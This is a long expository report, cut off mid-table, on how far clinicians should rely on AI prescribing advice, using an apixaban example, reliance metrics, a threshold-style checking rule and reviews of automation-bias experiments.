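# Clinician reliance on AI decision support in prescribing: how it should and does vary with the drug, the patient and the record

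## AI advice in prescribing and what appropriate reliance means

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. In prescribing, that advice can be a warning about two drugs that interact, an estimate of bleeding risk, a suggested dose, or a complete prescription ready to sign. This software is not always right, so the clinician has to judge its advice. The clinician can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting sound advice, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. How much checking this takes depends on the drug, the patient and how well the record still describes that patient.

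A doctor might be treating an 81-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. The doctor has to renew her statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and choose a dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant that makes clots less likely. Too little apixaban leaves her exposed to a stroke, while too much can make her bleed. The right dose depends on her age, weight and kidney function. Apixaban is therefore a high-risk drug, meaning that the wrong choice or dose is likely to cause serious harm. A mistake over the statin renewal would usually matter less.

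### The systems and the roles they take

The most familiar system is the fixed-rule alert. Electronic prescribing is now routine, which makes its built-in alerts one of the most common forms of decision support that clinicians meet (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*). In the study's simulated system, an alert appeared once the prescriber had entered a drug, giving a general warning and then the details. The prescriber could then remove the drug or enter a reason and override the alert. If the 81-year-old's doctor added a drug that interacts with apixaban, an alert should appear, but only if somebody has written a rule for that pair of drugs.

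A risk model combines many items from the record into a probability, such as the chance of a major bleed within a year. The doctor must still use that number to decide on the drug and the dose. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can take in the clinical notes, medicine list and laboratory results together and respond in prose. They can point out a duplicated drug or propose a dose with reasons. Because they can do such varied tasks, their mistakes are harder to anticipate than those of a fixed rule. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent and assured wording may convey more confidence than the content deserves, though it acknowledges that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Agents are programs that carry out a sequence of actions. An agent for renewals might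 check when the woman last received her statin, ask her about side effects and send the prescription to the pharmacy.

How much of the decision remains with the clinician depends on the software's role rather than its type. The same language model can take any of four roles. It can *advise*, leaving the doctor to read the suggestion and write the prescription. It can *draft*, filling in a prescription that the doctor then edits or discards. It can *act after approval*, preparing everything and starting the renewal once the doctor consents. Or it can *act alone*, issuing a renewal that no one has individually approved. A system that acts alone needs a way to stop and pass a case to a clinician, known as escalation, for example when a patient reports muscle pain or her record lacks a recent blood test.

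In the first three roles, the doctor can accept, reject or change what the system proposes for each patient. When the system acts alone, the doctor no longer makes that decision. Instead, a clinician or an institution relies on the system when deciding in advance which prescriptions it can handle and when it must escalate.

Another way to grade these systems is by what they influence. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) reports on six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with clinicians, patients, students and other staff. The workshops used five scenarios in which AI had increasingly deep influence: informing the patient, informing the clinician, affecting who is seen first, proposing a diagnosis and recommending treatment. Participants demanded more transparency as the perceived risk of the scenario rose, and 84% put human review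 of automated decisions at the top. This was one self-selected panel with 20 to 29 people at each session, so the percentage is weak evidence about clinicians in general. The scale is still useful because it separates depth of influence from role. A tool that only summarises the woman's chart ranks low on this scale, but if the summary repeats an old weight, it can still lead her doctor to prescribe the wrong dose of apixaban.

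### How many physicians use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew responses from 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. In the survey, 72% named at least one AI use in their practice, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Part of the rise may come from changes in the survey, since the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 in 2026 and the association began to count partly completed questionnaires. The 72% is a better measure of use than the survey's headline figure of 81%, which includes a further 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, an article for the association's own news service, describes the 81% as a use rate. All the figures are self-reported.

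Most of this use is for reading and writing. Among physicians, 39% used AI to summarize research and standards of care, 30% for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes, 28% to document visits and billing, 28% to summarize charts, and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The American Medical Association gives no figure for prescribing. The closest use it reports is predicting health risks, quality gaps and treatment outcomes. Among physicians who considered this relevant to their practice, about 41% already used AI for it or expected to start within the year.

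The survey therefore cannot show how many physicians prescribe with the help of AI, and counting only tools built for prescribing would probably undercount them. A doctor who looks up anticoagulant dosing in an AI summary of the guidelines is relying on AI for the prescription, even though no system has recommended one for that patient. Such lookups may be very common. O'Reilly repeats OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use its tool, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, every day. The JAMA Network has a content agreement with the company.

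### Errors of reliance, and why trust is a separate matter

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when a system recommends the full dose of apixaban for a patient whose kidney function calls for less, and the doctor prescribes it. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring sound advice, as when the system recommends the lower dose for that patient but the doctor prescribes the full dose, sure that it will be fine.

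Both terms describe how a decision turned out, whereas *automation bias* is a tendency in the person deciding and one cause of over-reliance. Researchers first described it in aviation. The usual definition, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, is that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring). In prescribing, this means the system's output replaces the clinician's own search for evidence and weighing of it. Finding the evidence is not enough if the clinician doesn't also weigh it. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed to expose a wrong recommendation and followed it anyway.

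Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, the clinician does something wrong because the system advised it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted computer readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation on heart tracings in a quarter of cases, leading to unnecessary anticoagulants and heart-rhythm drugs in 10%. Lyell and colleagues also counted it as a commission error when a false alert led a participant to withhold a safe medicine. In an *omission error*, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. If the woman's doctor adds a drug that interacts with apixaban and assumes the combination is safe because the software shows no warning, that is an omission error, even though there was no advice to accept or reject.

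*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier research on automation in distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an adviser will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is observable behaviour. The two often go together, but a person may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular suggestion. Calibration is a property of the system. Its stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, regardless of how the clinician responds.

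Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and notes that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A doctor who rates a dosing tool highly may never have had to choose between its recommendation and her own judgment.

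### Measuring reliance with two decisions

The standard experiment comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two roles in it: a "judge", who must decide, and an "advisor", which is now the AI. As the judge, the participant makes a first decision unaided, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision.

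The doctor's first decision, made before seeing the AI's advice, is needed to distinguish reliance from agreement. If a doctor and an AI both choose the lower dose of apixaban, the doctor may have relied on the AI or may simply have known the answer. The final decision shows whether the doctor followed the AI only if the two disagreed at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), in which 46 lay participants distinguished colds, influenza and dengue fever with AI help, likewise notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision matches the advice.

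Schemmer and colleagues accordingly set aside the cases of initial agreement and built two measures from the rest:

- **Relative AI-reliance** = cases in which the clinician was wrong, the AI was right and the clinician switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the clinician was right, the AI was wrong and the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong.

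Relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance each run from 0 to 1. A low relative AI-reliance indicates under-reliance, and a low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. The following example uses 100 invented dosing decisions and assumes that the clinician never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

| First decision and advice | Cases | What the clinician does | Right at the end |
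|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps in 8 | 12 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | Keeps in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
| All cases | 100 | | 79 |

Relative AI-reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. The clinician would have been right 70 times alone and is right 79 times with the advice, but adopting every recommendation would have given 80 correct decisions. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and AI together do better than either would alone, so this clinician's reliance does not meet their standard.

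The two measures have to be read together. A clinician who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who never follows it scores 0 and 1. One who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores about 0.3 and 0.7. The two scores add up to 1 in all these cases, so a sum above 1, such as the 1.3 of the clinician in the example, indicates some ability to tell good advice from bad.

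Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the selected reviews. Among participants who saw only the advice, relative AI-reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures add up to only 1.02, which is what one would expect from people who mostly stuck to their first answer whatever the AI advised. In the group that also saw which words had most influenced the AI, relative AI-reliance rose to 0.39 while relative self-reliance stayed much the same. Ratings of trust were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in reliance.

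In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate how often a person follows the AI from how well that person chooses when to follow it. They start with the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker follows the AI, which is 15 out of 30 in the invented series. If the facts of each case were enough for an ideal decision-maker to see who was right, that person would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and finish with 90 correct decisions. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the AI only 15 times, as the clinician did, would choose the right cases every time and finish with 85. The clinician finished with 79, losing five correct decisions by following the AI too seldom and six by following it in the wrong cases. Telling the clinician how accurate the AI is might help with the first five, but avoiding the other six losses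 would require some way of recognising which recommendations are bad.

Researchers count reliance in different ways, and the choice can change the result a good deal, so percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted the same events. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used measures of the kind Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Another ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores the first decision. On that view, our clinician accepted wrong advice in 13 of the 20 cases in which the AI was wrong, or 65%, because the ten cases where both were wrong from the start count as over-reliance. If we count only the other ten cases, in which the clinician was right at first, the clinician switched to the AI's wrong answer in three, or 30%. The remaining two experiments used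 a third scheme, which sorts outcomes by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful and labels a switch from a wrong answer to a right one "beneficial over-reliance".

### What the two measures leave out

A relative self-reliance of 0.7 means that the clinician gave up a right answer in three cases out of ten. The figure is the same whether those cases were three statin renewals at a slightly unsuitable strength or three patients like the 81-year-old who went home with too much anticoagulant. Guo and colleagues criticise accept-or-reject measures for this reason and propose scoring each error by its consequences. They also point out that such measures treat cases where the clinician and the AI were about equally likely to be right the same as cases where one was far more likely to be right.

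The two measures also count lucky decisions as appropriate reliance. A doctor who keeps the lower dose of apixaban after checking the woman's kidney function and one who keeps it out of habit count equally towards relative self-reliance. Over many cases, guessing can usually be detected because the two measures sum to about 1, but a single correct answer doesn't show how the doctor reached it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to spot, from random errors, which have no pattern to recognise. If all of an AI's errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to always follow it if it was better than the doctor on average and never follow it if it was worse, and case-by-case judgment would add nothing.

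The scheme works poorly for advice written in prose. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* observes that most reliance studies use systems that predict a single label, which a person can accept or reject. A language model reviewing the woman's medicines might propose the right apixaban dose, give a mistaken reason for it and also recommend stopping the statin. A doctor could sensibly adopt the dose, ignore the reason and keep the statin. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* lists modifying the output alongside accepting and rejecting it, but neither measure accounts for modification.

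In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to what they knew. The definitions of reliance carry over fairly easily to medicine, but the typical values may not, since a doctor has training, responsibility for the patient and usually other patients waiting.

Appropriate reliance is hard to measure outside the laboratory, mainly because there is often no record of what the doctor decided before seeing the advice. Fixed-rule alerts are a partial exception, because the order the doctor entered before the alert appeared is a rough first decision, and the software can log whether an override followed. With a drafted prescription, the doctor sees the proposal before forming a view, or at least before recording one. Even a recorded first decision may not stay independent of the AI for long. Von Felten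 and colleagues observed that repeated use of their tool could influence the estimates people gave before they saw its advice. Clinics may also learn the right answer late or never, whereas an experimenter knows it in every case.

A clinic can easily count how often its doctors accept the AI's advice, but the same acceptance rate can go with different numbers of correct decisions. In the invented series, the final decision matched the AI's advice in 85 of 100 cases, including 15 in which the clinician switched to it. At that acceptance rate, a clinician who switched only when the AI was right would have finished with 85 correct decisions, while one who gave up every right answer that the AI contradicted would have finished with 65.

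## How possible harm and the cost of checking set the right level of reliance

Researchers can measure appropriate reliance because they know the right answers. But the doctor choosing a dose of apixaban for the 81-year-old woman has to decide how far to rely on the AI before anyone knows whether its advice is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates two standards that studies often mix up. Outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate reliance as defined earlier, depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person deferred to the AI when its expected performance was better than their own. By this second standard, a doctor who accepts a statin renewal from a highly accurate system has relied on it well, even if the renewal turns out to be one of its rare mistakes.

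The doctor can also check the advice before deciding, but checking takes time and may mislead her. Medicine has a well-known method for the very similar choice of whether to treat a patient, leave the patient untreated or order a test first.

### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi on that paper, defines the method's two main quantities. The benefit is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. Both are measured in the same units.

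If q is the probability of disease, treatment brings an average gain of q × benefit and an average loss of (1 − q) × harm. The doctor should treat when the gain is larger:

q × benefit > (1 − q) × harm

Adding q × harm to both sides and dividing by the sum of harm and benefit gives the treatment threshold:

q > harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

*How do physicians decide to treat* uses the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. If the benefit of an antibiotic were nine times its harm, the doctor should prescribe it once the probability of infection passed a threshold of 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

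The formula has to change for the woman with atrial fibrillation, because the uncertainty is about whether she will have a stroke, not about her diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a separate threshold for treatments that prevent an event. Treatment is justified when the risk of the event without it exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. Suppose that apixaban caused a serious bleed in 2% of such patients each year and prevented 80% of strokes (both figures are invented). The threshold would be a stroke risk of 2.5% a year. The paper also weights the harm by how much the patient minds it. If a bleed mattered half as much to the woman as a stroke, her threshold would fall to 1.25%.

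Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a test, which splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worth doing only between the two, because elsewhere its result would not shift the probability enough to justify a different decision.

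Doctors often don't act at the calculated threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of tuberculosis and found calculated thresholds of around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible reason is that clinicians gave more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one from untreated disease. Their thresholds did vary with the possible harm. In a study of hypothetical hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, the treatment threshold was 79.6% for a stable patient and 3.4% for an unstable one.

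### A rule for checking AI advice

Checking AI advice resembles a diagnostic test in which the condition to detect is an error in the advice. The rule below is this report's own simple model and uses six quantities:

- **p** = the chance that the advice is wrong
- **L** = the harm if the clinician carries out wrong advice
- **d** = the chance that a check finds the error
- **c** = the cost of checking, mainly the clinician's time
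- **f** = the chance that a check leads the clinician to reject sound advice
- **B** = the loss from rejecting sound advice

Checking pays when:

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the average harm the check prevents. The right side is the cost of doing the check plus the average loss from the sound advice it spoils. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives an expression of the same form for the net benefit of a diagnostic test, where d corresponds to the test's sensitivity and f to its false-positive rate.

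The numbers in the following table are invented. One unit of harm is the loss from wrongly refusing a statin renewal.

| | Statin renewal | Apixaban dose | Apixaban dose, weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| d | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| L | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| f | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Harm prevented by checking | 0.028 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
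| Total cost of checking | 0.079 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Average loss if the doctor accepts without checking | 0.04 | 3 | 3 |
| Average loss if the doctor checks | 0.09 | 2.09 | 3.29 |
| Average loss if the doctor always rejects | 0.98 | 38 | 38 |

For the statin, the cost of checking exceeds the harm it prevents, so the doctor should accept the renewal without checking, even though two renewals in a hundred will be wrong. For apixaban, checking prevents 2.1 units of harm at a cost of 1.19, so the doctor should check the dose.

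The result for apixaban reverses if the check finds only 30% of errors, as a glance to see whether the dose looks familiar might. Such a check prevents 0.9 units of harm, too little to justify the effort of checking. Accepting the advice unchecked is still just as risky, so the doctor needs a better check, such as recalculating the dose from the woman's age, weight and kidney function.

Time is a small part of the cost of checking for apixaban. Of the 1.19 units, 1.14 come from sound advice that the doctor wrongly rejects, so the weaker check would not be worth doing even if it took no time. But if f fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the cost would drop to 0.43 units and even the weaker check would be worth doing. False rejections matter this much because, at an error rate of 5%, there are 19 sound recommendations for every wrong one.

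Checks can do damage in this way. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), two language models reviewed a third model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly on its own. When reviewing, one corrected 98 errors but made 122 right answers wrong, which left fewer correct answers than if nobody had checked. The other corrected 93 errors and made only 66 right answers wrong. The totals imply that the third model began with 786 right answers, so the reviewers had similar values of d (about 0.46 and 0.43) but different values of f (about 0.16 and 0.08). These values don't carry over to prescribing, because the reviewers were AI models rather than clinicians, but they do show that accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how well a person or system will check.

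### Why higher stakes call for more checking but not more rejection

With the invented numbers, by far the worst policy would be for a doctor to reject every AI recommendation about apixaban because the drug seems too dangerous to leave to an AI. Rejecting them all would result in a loss of 38 units per prescription, against 3 for accepting them all, because most of the rejected advice would have been sound.

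If no check were available, the doctor should reject the advice only when p exceeded B ÷ (B + L). This is the treatment threshold with rejection in place of treatment. For apixaban, it is 40%. With the better check available, the doctor should check when p is between about 3% and 68%, and reject the advice without checking only when p is higher.

If both L and B for the statin were 20 times as large, checking would become worthwhile at an error rate of 2.3% instead of 5.6%, because the time it takes would matter less relative to the possible harm. The error rate at which the doctor should reject unchecked advice, if no check were available, would stay at 33%, because it depends only on the ratio of L to B. That rate would fall if wrong advice became more harmful but refusing sound advice did not, as might be the case for a new drug that has serious side effects and that the patient can safely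 do without.

The same reasoning applies once a check has raised a doubt. With the better apixaban check, a doubt means there is about a 55% chance that the advice is wrong, which is above the 40% needed to justify rejecting it. With the weaker check, the chance is only about 34%. The doctor should then look more closely rather than reject the advice, because most of the advice that this check calls into question is sound.

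Feelings about blame can push clinicians to reject the AI's advice. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes a version of the treatment threshold that replaces benefit with regret over failing to give a necessary treatment, and harm with regret over giving a harmful one. A doctor who would blame herself for a bleed on apixaban, but would blame the disease for a stroke, gives too little weight to B when the AI correctly recommends the full dose.

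Measures that make people think harder can also lead them to reject more of an AI's advice without getting better at telling which advice is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with such measures, one of which made people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. Participants followed less of both the AI's wrong advice and its correct advice.

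### How the drug and the patient change the terms

The rule helps separate the different ways a prescription can be risky. The entries below follow from the definitions of the terms and are not measured effects.

| Property | Likely effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| Narrow margin between an effective and a harmful dose | Raises L, and raises p because a smaller deviation counts as an error |
| Harm that is hard to reverse | Raises L |
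| Long delay before harm shows | Raises L, because the patient may take the wrong dose for months, and makes p harder to learn |
| Harm from stopping or withholding the drug | Raises B |
| Frailty or poor kidney function | Raises L, and may raise B |
| Many illnesses and medicines | May raise p and c, and lower d |
| Out-of-date record | Raises p, and lowers d if the check uses the same record |

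Apixaban has several of these properties. The drug clears from the body within days, but a bleed into the brain can do permanent damage, so L is high. B is also high because of the risk of stroke. Her age adds to both risks. A patient's complexity probably makes checking slower, since there are more facts to compare, but whether it also raises the AI's error rate would have to be measured.

How soon harm appears matters partly because later monitoring can serve as a second check. If a wrong dose quickly produces a symptom or an abnormal blood test, someone may correct it before it does much damage, which lowers L. If the damage builds unnoticed, the clinic gets no warning and also learns little about how often the system's advice is wrong.

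An out-of-date record can cause an error that even a careful check misses. Suppose the AI calculates the apixaban dose from a weight recorded for the woman two years ago. A doctor who repeats the calculation with the same weight will get the same answer, however carefully she does it. For that error d is zero, and the only useful check is to weigh the patient.

### How long to check, and who bears the cost

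Under the rule, a doctor either checks or doesn't, but a longer check usually finds more errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. By his formula, the best checking time is about nine minutes at an error rate of 5% and about twelve minutes at 10%.

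As long as the system makes enough errors to be worth checking, a worker who knows its true error rate will therefore miss an error in the same share of all drafts, about 0.85% in this example, whatever that rate is. A better system makes the work faster because the worker reasonably spends less time checking, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce the number missed.

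Lijo also finds that trusting a system too much loses more time than trusting it too little. In the same example, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the missed errors are counted, provided that errors are common enough for this worker still to do some checking. A worker who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes. Lijo therefore advises erring on the side of distrust. But his model assumes that checking never raises false alarms, so extra checking never leads a worker to reject a right answer. His advice is much less secure for apixaban, where false rejections account for most of the loss from checking.

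Even a well-informed person can have reason to accept advice that is worse than their own judgment. Under the rule Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) give in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a person should accept an AI's answer if its chance of being right is lower than their own by no more than the effort of solving the problem divided by the stakes. The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a doctor would be right 95% of the time alone, the AI is right 90% of the time, and working out the answer takes 1 unit of effort. If the stakes are 10 units, the AI needs to be right at least 85% of the time, so she should accept its answer. If the stakes are 100 units, it needs to be right at least 94% of the time, so she should work out the answer herself.

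That calculation uses the doctor's own stakes, and the patient's may be much larger. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that a worker who rationally weighs personal effort against personal consequences may check less than the institution would want. In the apixaban example, the better check would be worth doing for the woman's sake if it took up to 0.96 units of time and attention. If her doctor felt only a tenth of the consequences, it would seem worthwhile only up to 0.096 units. Huang and colleagues also find that two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to find errors may behave quite differently, with one checking the AI's work and the other accepting it unread.

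Some experimental evidence suggests that people adjust their reliance on AI to the stakes and the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more and when the AI's explanation was easier to check. Solving mazes is very different from prescribing, and a small cash bonus is a weak stand-in for a patient's safety, but the results are evidence against the idea that over-reliance is simply a fixed habit.

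Buyers of AI systems rarely learn how easy the errors are to find. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an article on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. According to the article, every pilot reports accuracy, but almost none report whether the system can detect its own errors or whether a reader can trace its citations. A hospital that knows only a dosing tool's accuracy can estimate p but not d, f or c.

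### Where the rule is weak

The most serious difficulty is that the doctor rarely knows p for a particular patient. A tool that is wrong in 5% of apixaban recommendations overall may be wrong in 1% of straightforward cases and 20% of cases like this patient's. Calibrated confidence would help if the calibration held for similar patients as well as on average.

A clinic can estimate p by auditing past recommendations, but this takes many cases. Lijo calculates that an audit would have to find no errors in 352 consecutive drafts to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below 0.85%. By the same method, a clinic would need about 100 consecutive audits without an error to show that apixaban errors were rare enough to make the better check unnecessary. Those audits would have to cover similar patients, and the clinic might have to start again with a new version of the system.

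Putting harms on one scale is also hard. Böttcher and Felder estimate the years of healthy life gained or lost, give them a monetary value and include the costs of treatment and testing. This makes it possible to compare a few minutes of a doctor's time with a stroke, but the result depends on the monetary value given to healthy life, which people may reasonably dispute. Gouvernet and colleagues note that people understand probabilities poorly and find it difficult to measure how much they value outcomes. They also suggest that people accept such methods more readily for decisions about populations than for decisions about individuals. The checking rule may likewise be more useful to a clinic deciding which prescriptions its doctors should always check than to a doctor with one patient.

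Exact values are not always necessary. Pauker and Kassirer's paper included a sensitivity analysis, which varies the estimates to see whether the conclusion changes. In the apixaban example, L could fall from 60 to about 35 before the better check stopped being worthwhile, if everything else stayed the same. The check would stop being worthwhile much sooner if it became less careful, because f must stay below about 5%. A clinic with little information might therefore learn more from finding out how often its doctors reject sound advice than from refining its estimate of the harm from a bleed.

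The rule also covers only one prescription at a time, while a doctor may have dozens to sign. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, uses the term "verification burden" for the mental effort of reviewing AI output and reconciling it with clinical judgment. The review offers this burden as a possible explanation for why some tools increased clinicians' workload, a hypothesis that still needs direct measurement. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes clinicians as having a "finite verification budget". It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to remember what the note leaves out.

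When attention is limited, the cost of one check includes the other checks the doctor will no longer have time to make. A check that blocks the prescription until someone responds can add to the cost by delaying treatment. Doctors therefore need a way to choose what to check. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes making human oversight proportionate to the potential harm to patients. That is a sensible start, but it takes only potential harm into account. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs (2026) uses a confidence score to choose which AI decisions an expert should review, aiming for as few reviews as possible while keeping the share of errors that escape review below a set limit. His experiments involved screening harmful requests to language models and labelling text and data. In prescribing, such a limit would count a missed statin error the same as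 a missed apixaban error, unless the clinic weighted each error by its harm.

A doctor who has time to check ten of 40 recommendations would do best to choose those where a check prevents the most harm per minute, after allowing for the risk that she wrongly changes a correct recommendation. These won't always be the prescriptions for the most dangerous drugs. If she can only glance at an apixaban dose, she would do better to ask a pharmacist to recalculate it and use the time to check a less dangerous prescription where she is likely to find an error.

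## When clinicians follow wrong advice

Under the checking rule, a doctor who accepts advice unchecked does so deliberately, because checking is not worth the effort. A clinician with automation bias may never consider whether to check. Researchers study automation bias by planting errors in the advice and counting how many end up in the final decision. They have done so with prescribing alerts, predictions of how patients will respond to a drug, diagnostic suggestions and mammogram readings.

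### Missing and false alerts

The first such experiment on electronic prescribing dates from 2017. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine short patient histories, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. Every list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

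The software gave no alerts in three scenarios, and the students knew this. In another three, it worked properly and flagged the unsafe drug. In the remaining three, it missed the unsafe drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally incorrect, told them to always double-check, and built a standard drug reference into the prescribing screens.

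| Software | Student missed the unsafe drug | Student withheld the safe comparison drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missing alert and false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students missed about half of the unsafe drugs without software and 77.8% with the faulty software, so the faulty software accounts for a rise of 28.7 percentage points in omission errors. The effect of the false alerts is easier to see, because few students would have withheld the safe drug on their own. But the missing alert and the false alert always occurred together, so a student who had just removed the wrongly flagged drug may have felt the problem was solved and stopped looking.

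Correct alerts cut omission errors, in which students missed an unsafe drug, by 40.8 percentage points, which was more than faulty alerts raised them. On these figures, alerts that caught more than about 41% of unsafe drugs would leave fewer of them undetected than no alerts would, provided that students reacted to each alert in the same way however reliable the software was. That calculation leaves out the safe medicines that patients would lose to false alerts. When Lyell and colleagues counted prescribing errors of every kind, however, faulty software raised errors by 86.6%, while correct alerts reduced them by 58.8%.

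Complicated cases did not detectably make the students more dependent on the software, although Lyell and colleagues had expected them to. The simple scenarios had six pieces of information and three medicines, and the complex ones had 17 pieces and eight medicines. With faulty software, students missed the unsafe drug in 79.2% of simple scenarios and 75.0% of complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the complex scenarios may not have been harder, because without alerts students missed 45.8% of the unsafe drugs in simple scenarios and 48.3% in complex ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about real patients with many illnesses. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation also made no detectable difference, perhaps because the half-finished order stayed on the screen and showed them where they had stopped.

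Practising doctors can also follow wrong advice, even though they have more experience of prescribing than students. Lyell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which general practitioners chose drugs for hypothetical patients, and some switched from a right choice to a wrong one after receiving incorrect advice.

### A wrong label that seems to confirm itself

A prescriber can check an alert against a drug reference, but a prediction about how a patient will respond is harder to check because the evidence arrives only after treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from that evidence. They recruited doctors through an online survey platform and analysed the results of 105 in a first experiment and 118 in a second.

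Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. With no other information about the patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues defined effectiveness as the difference between those two rates, so the correct rating on their scale from 0 to 100 was 50 for both label groups. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

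| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
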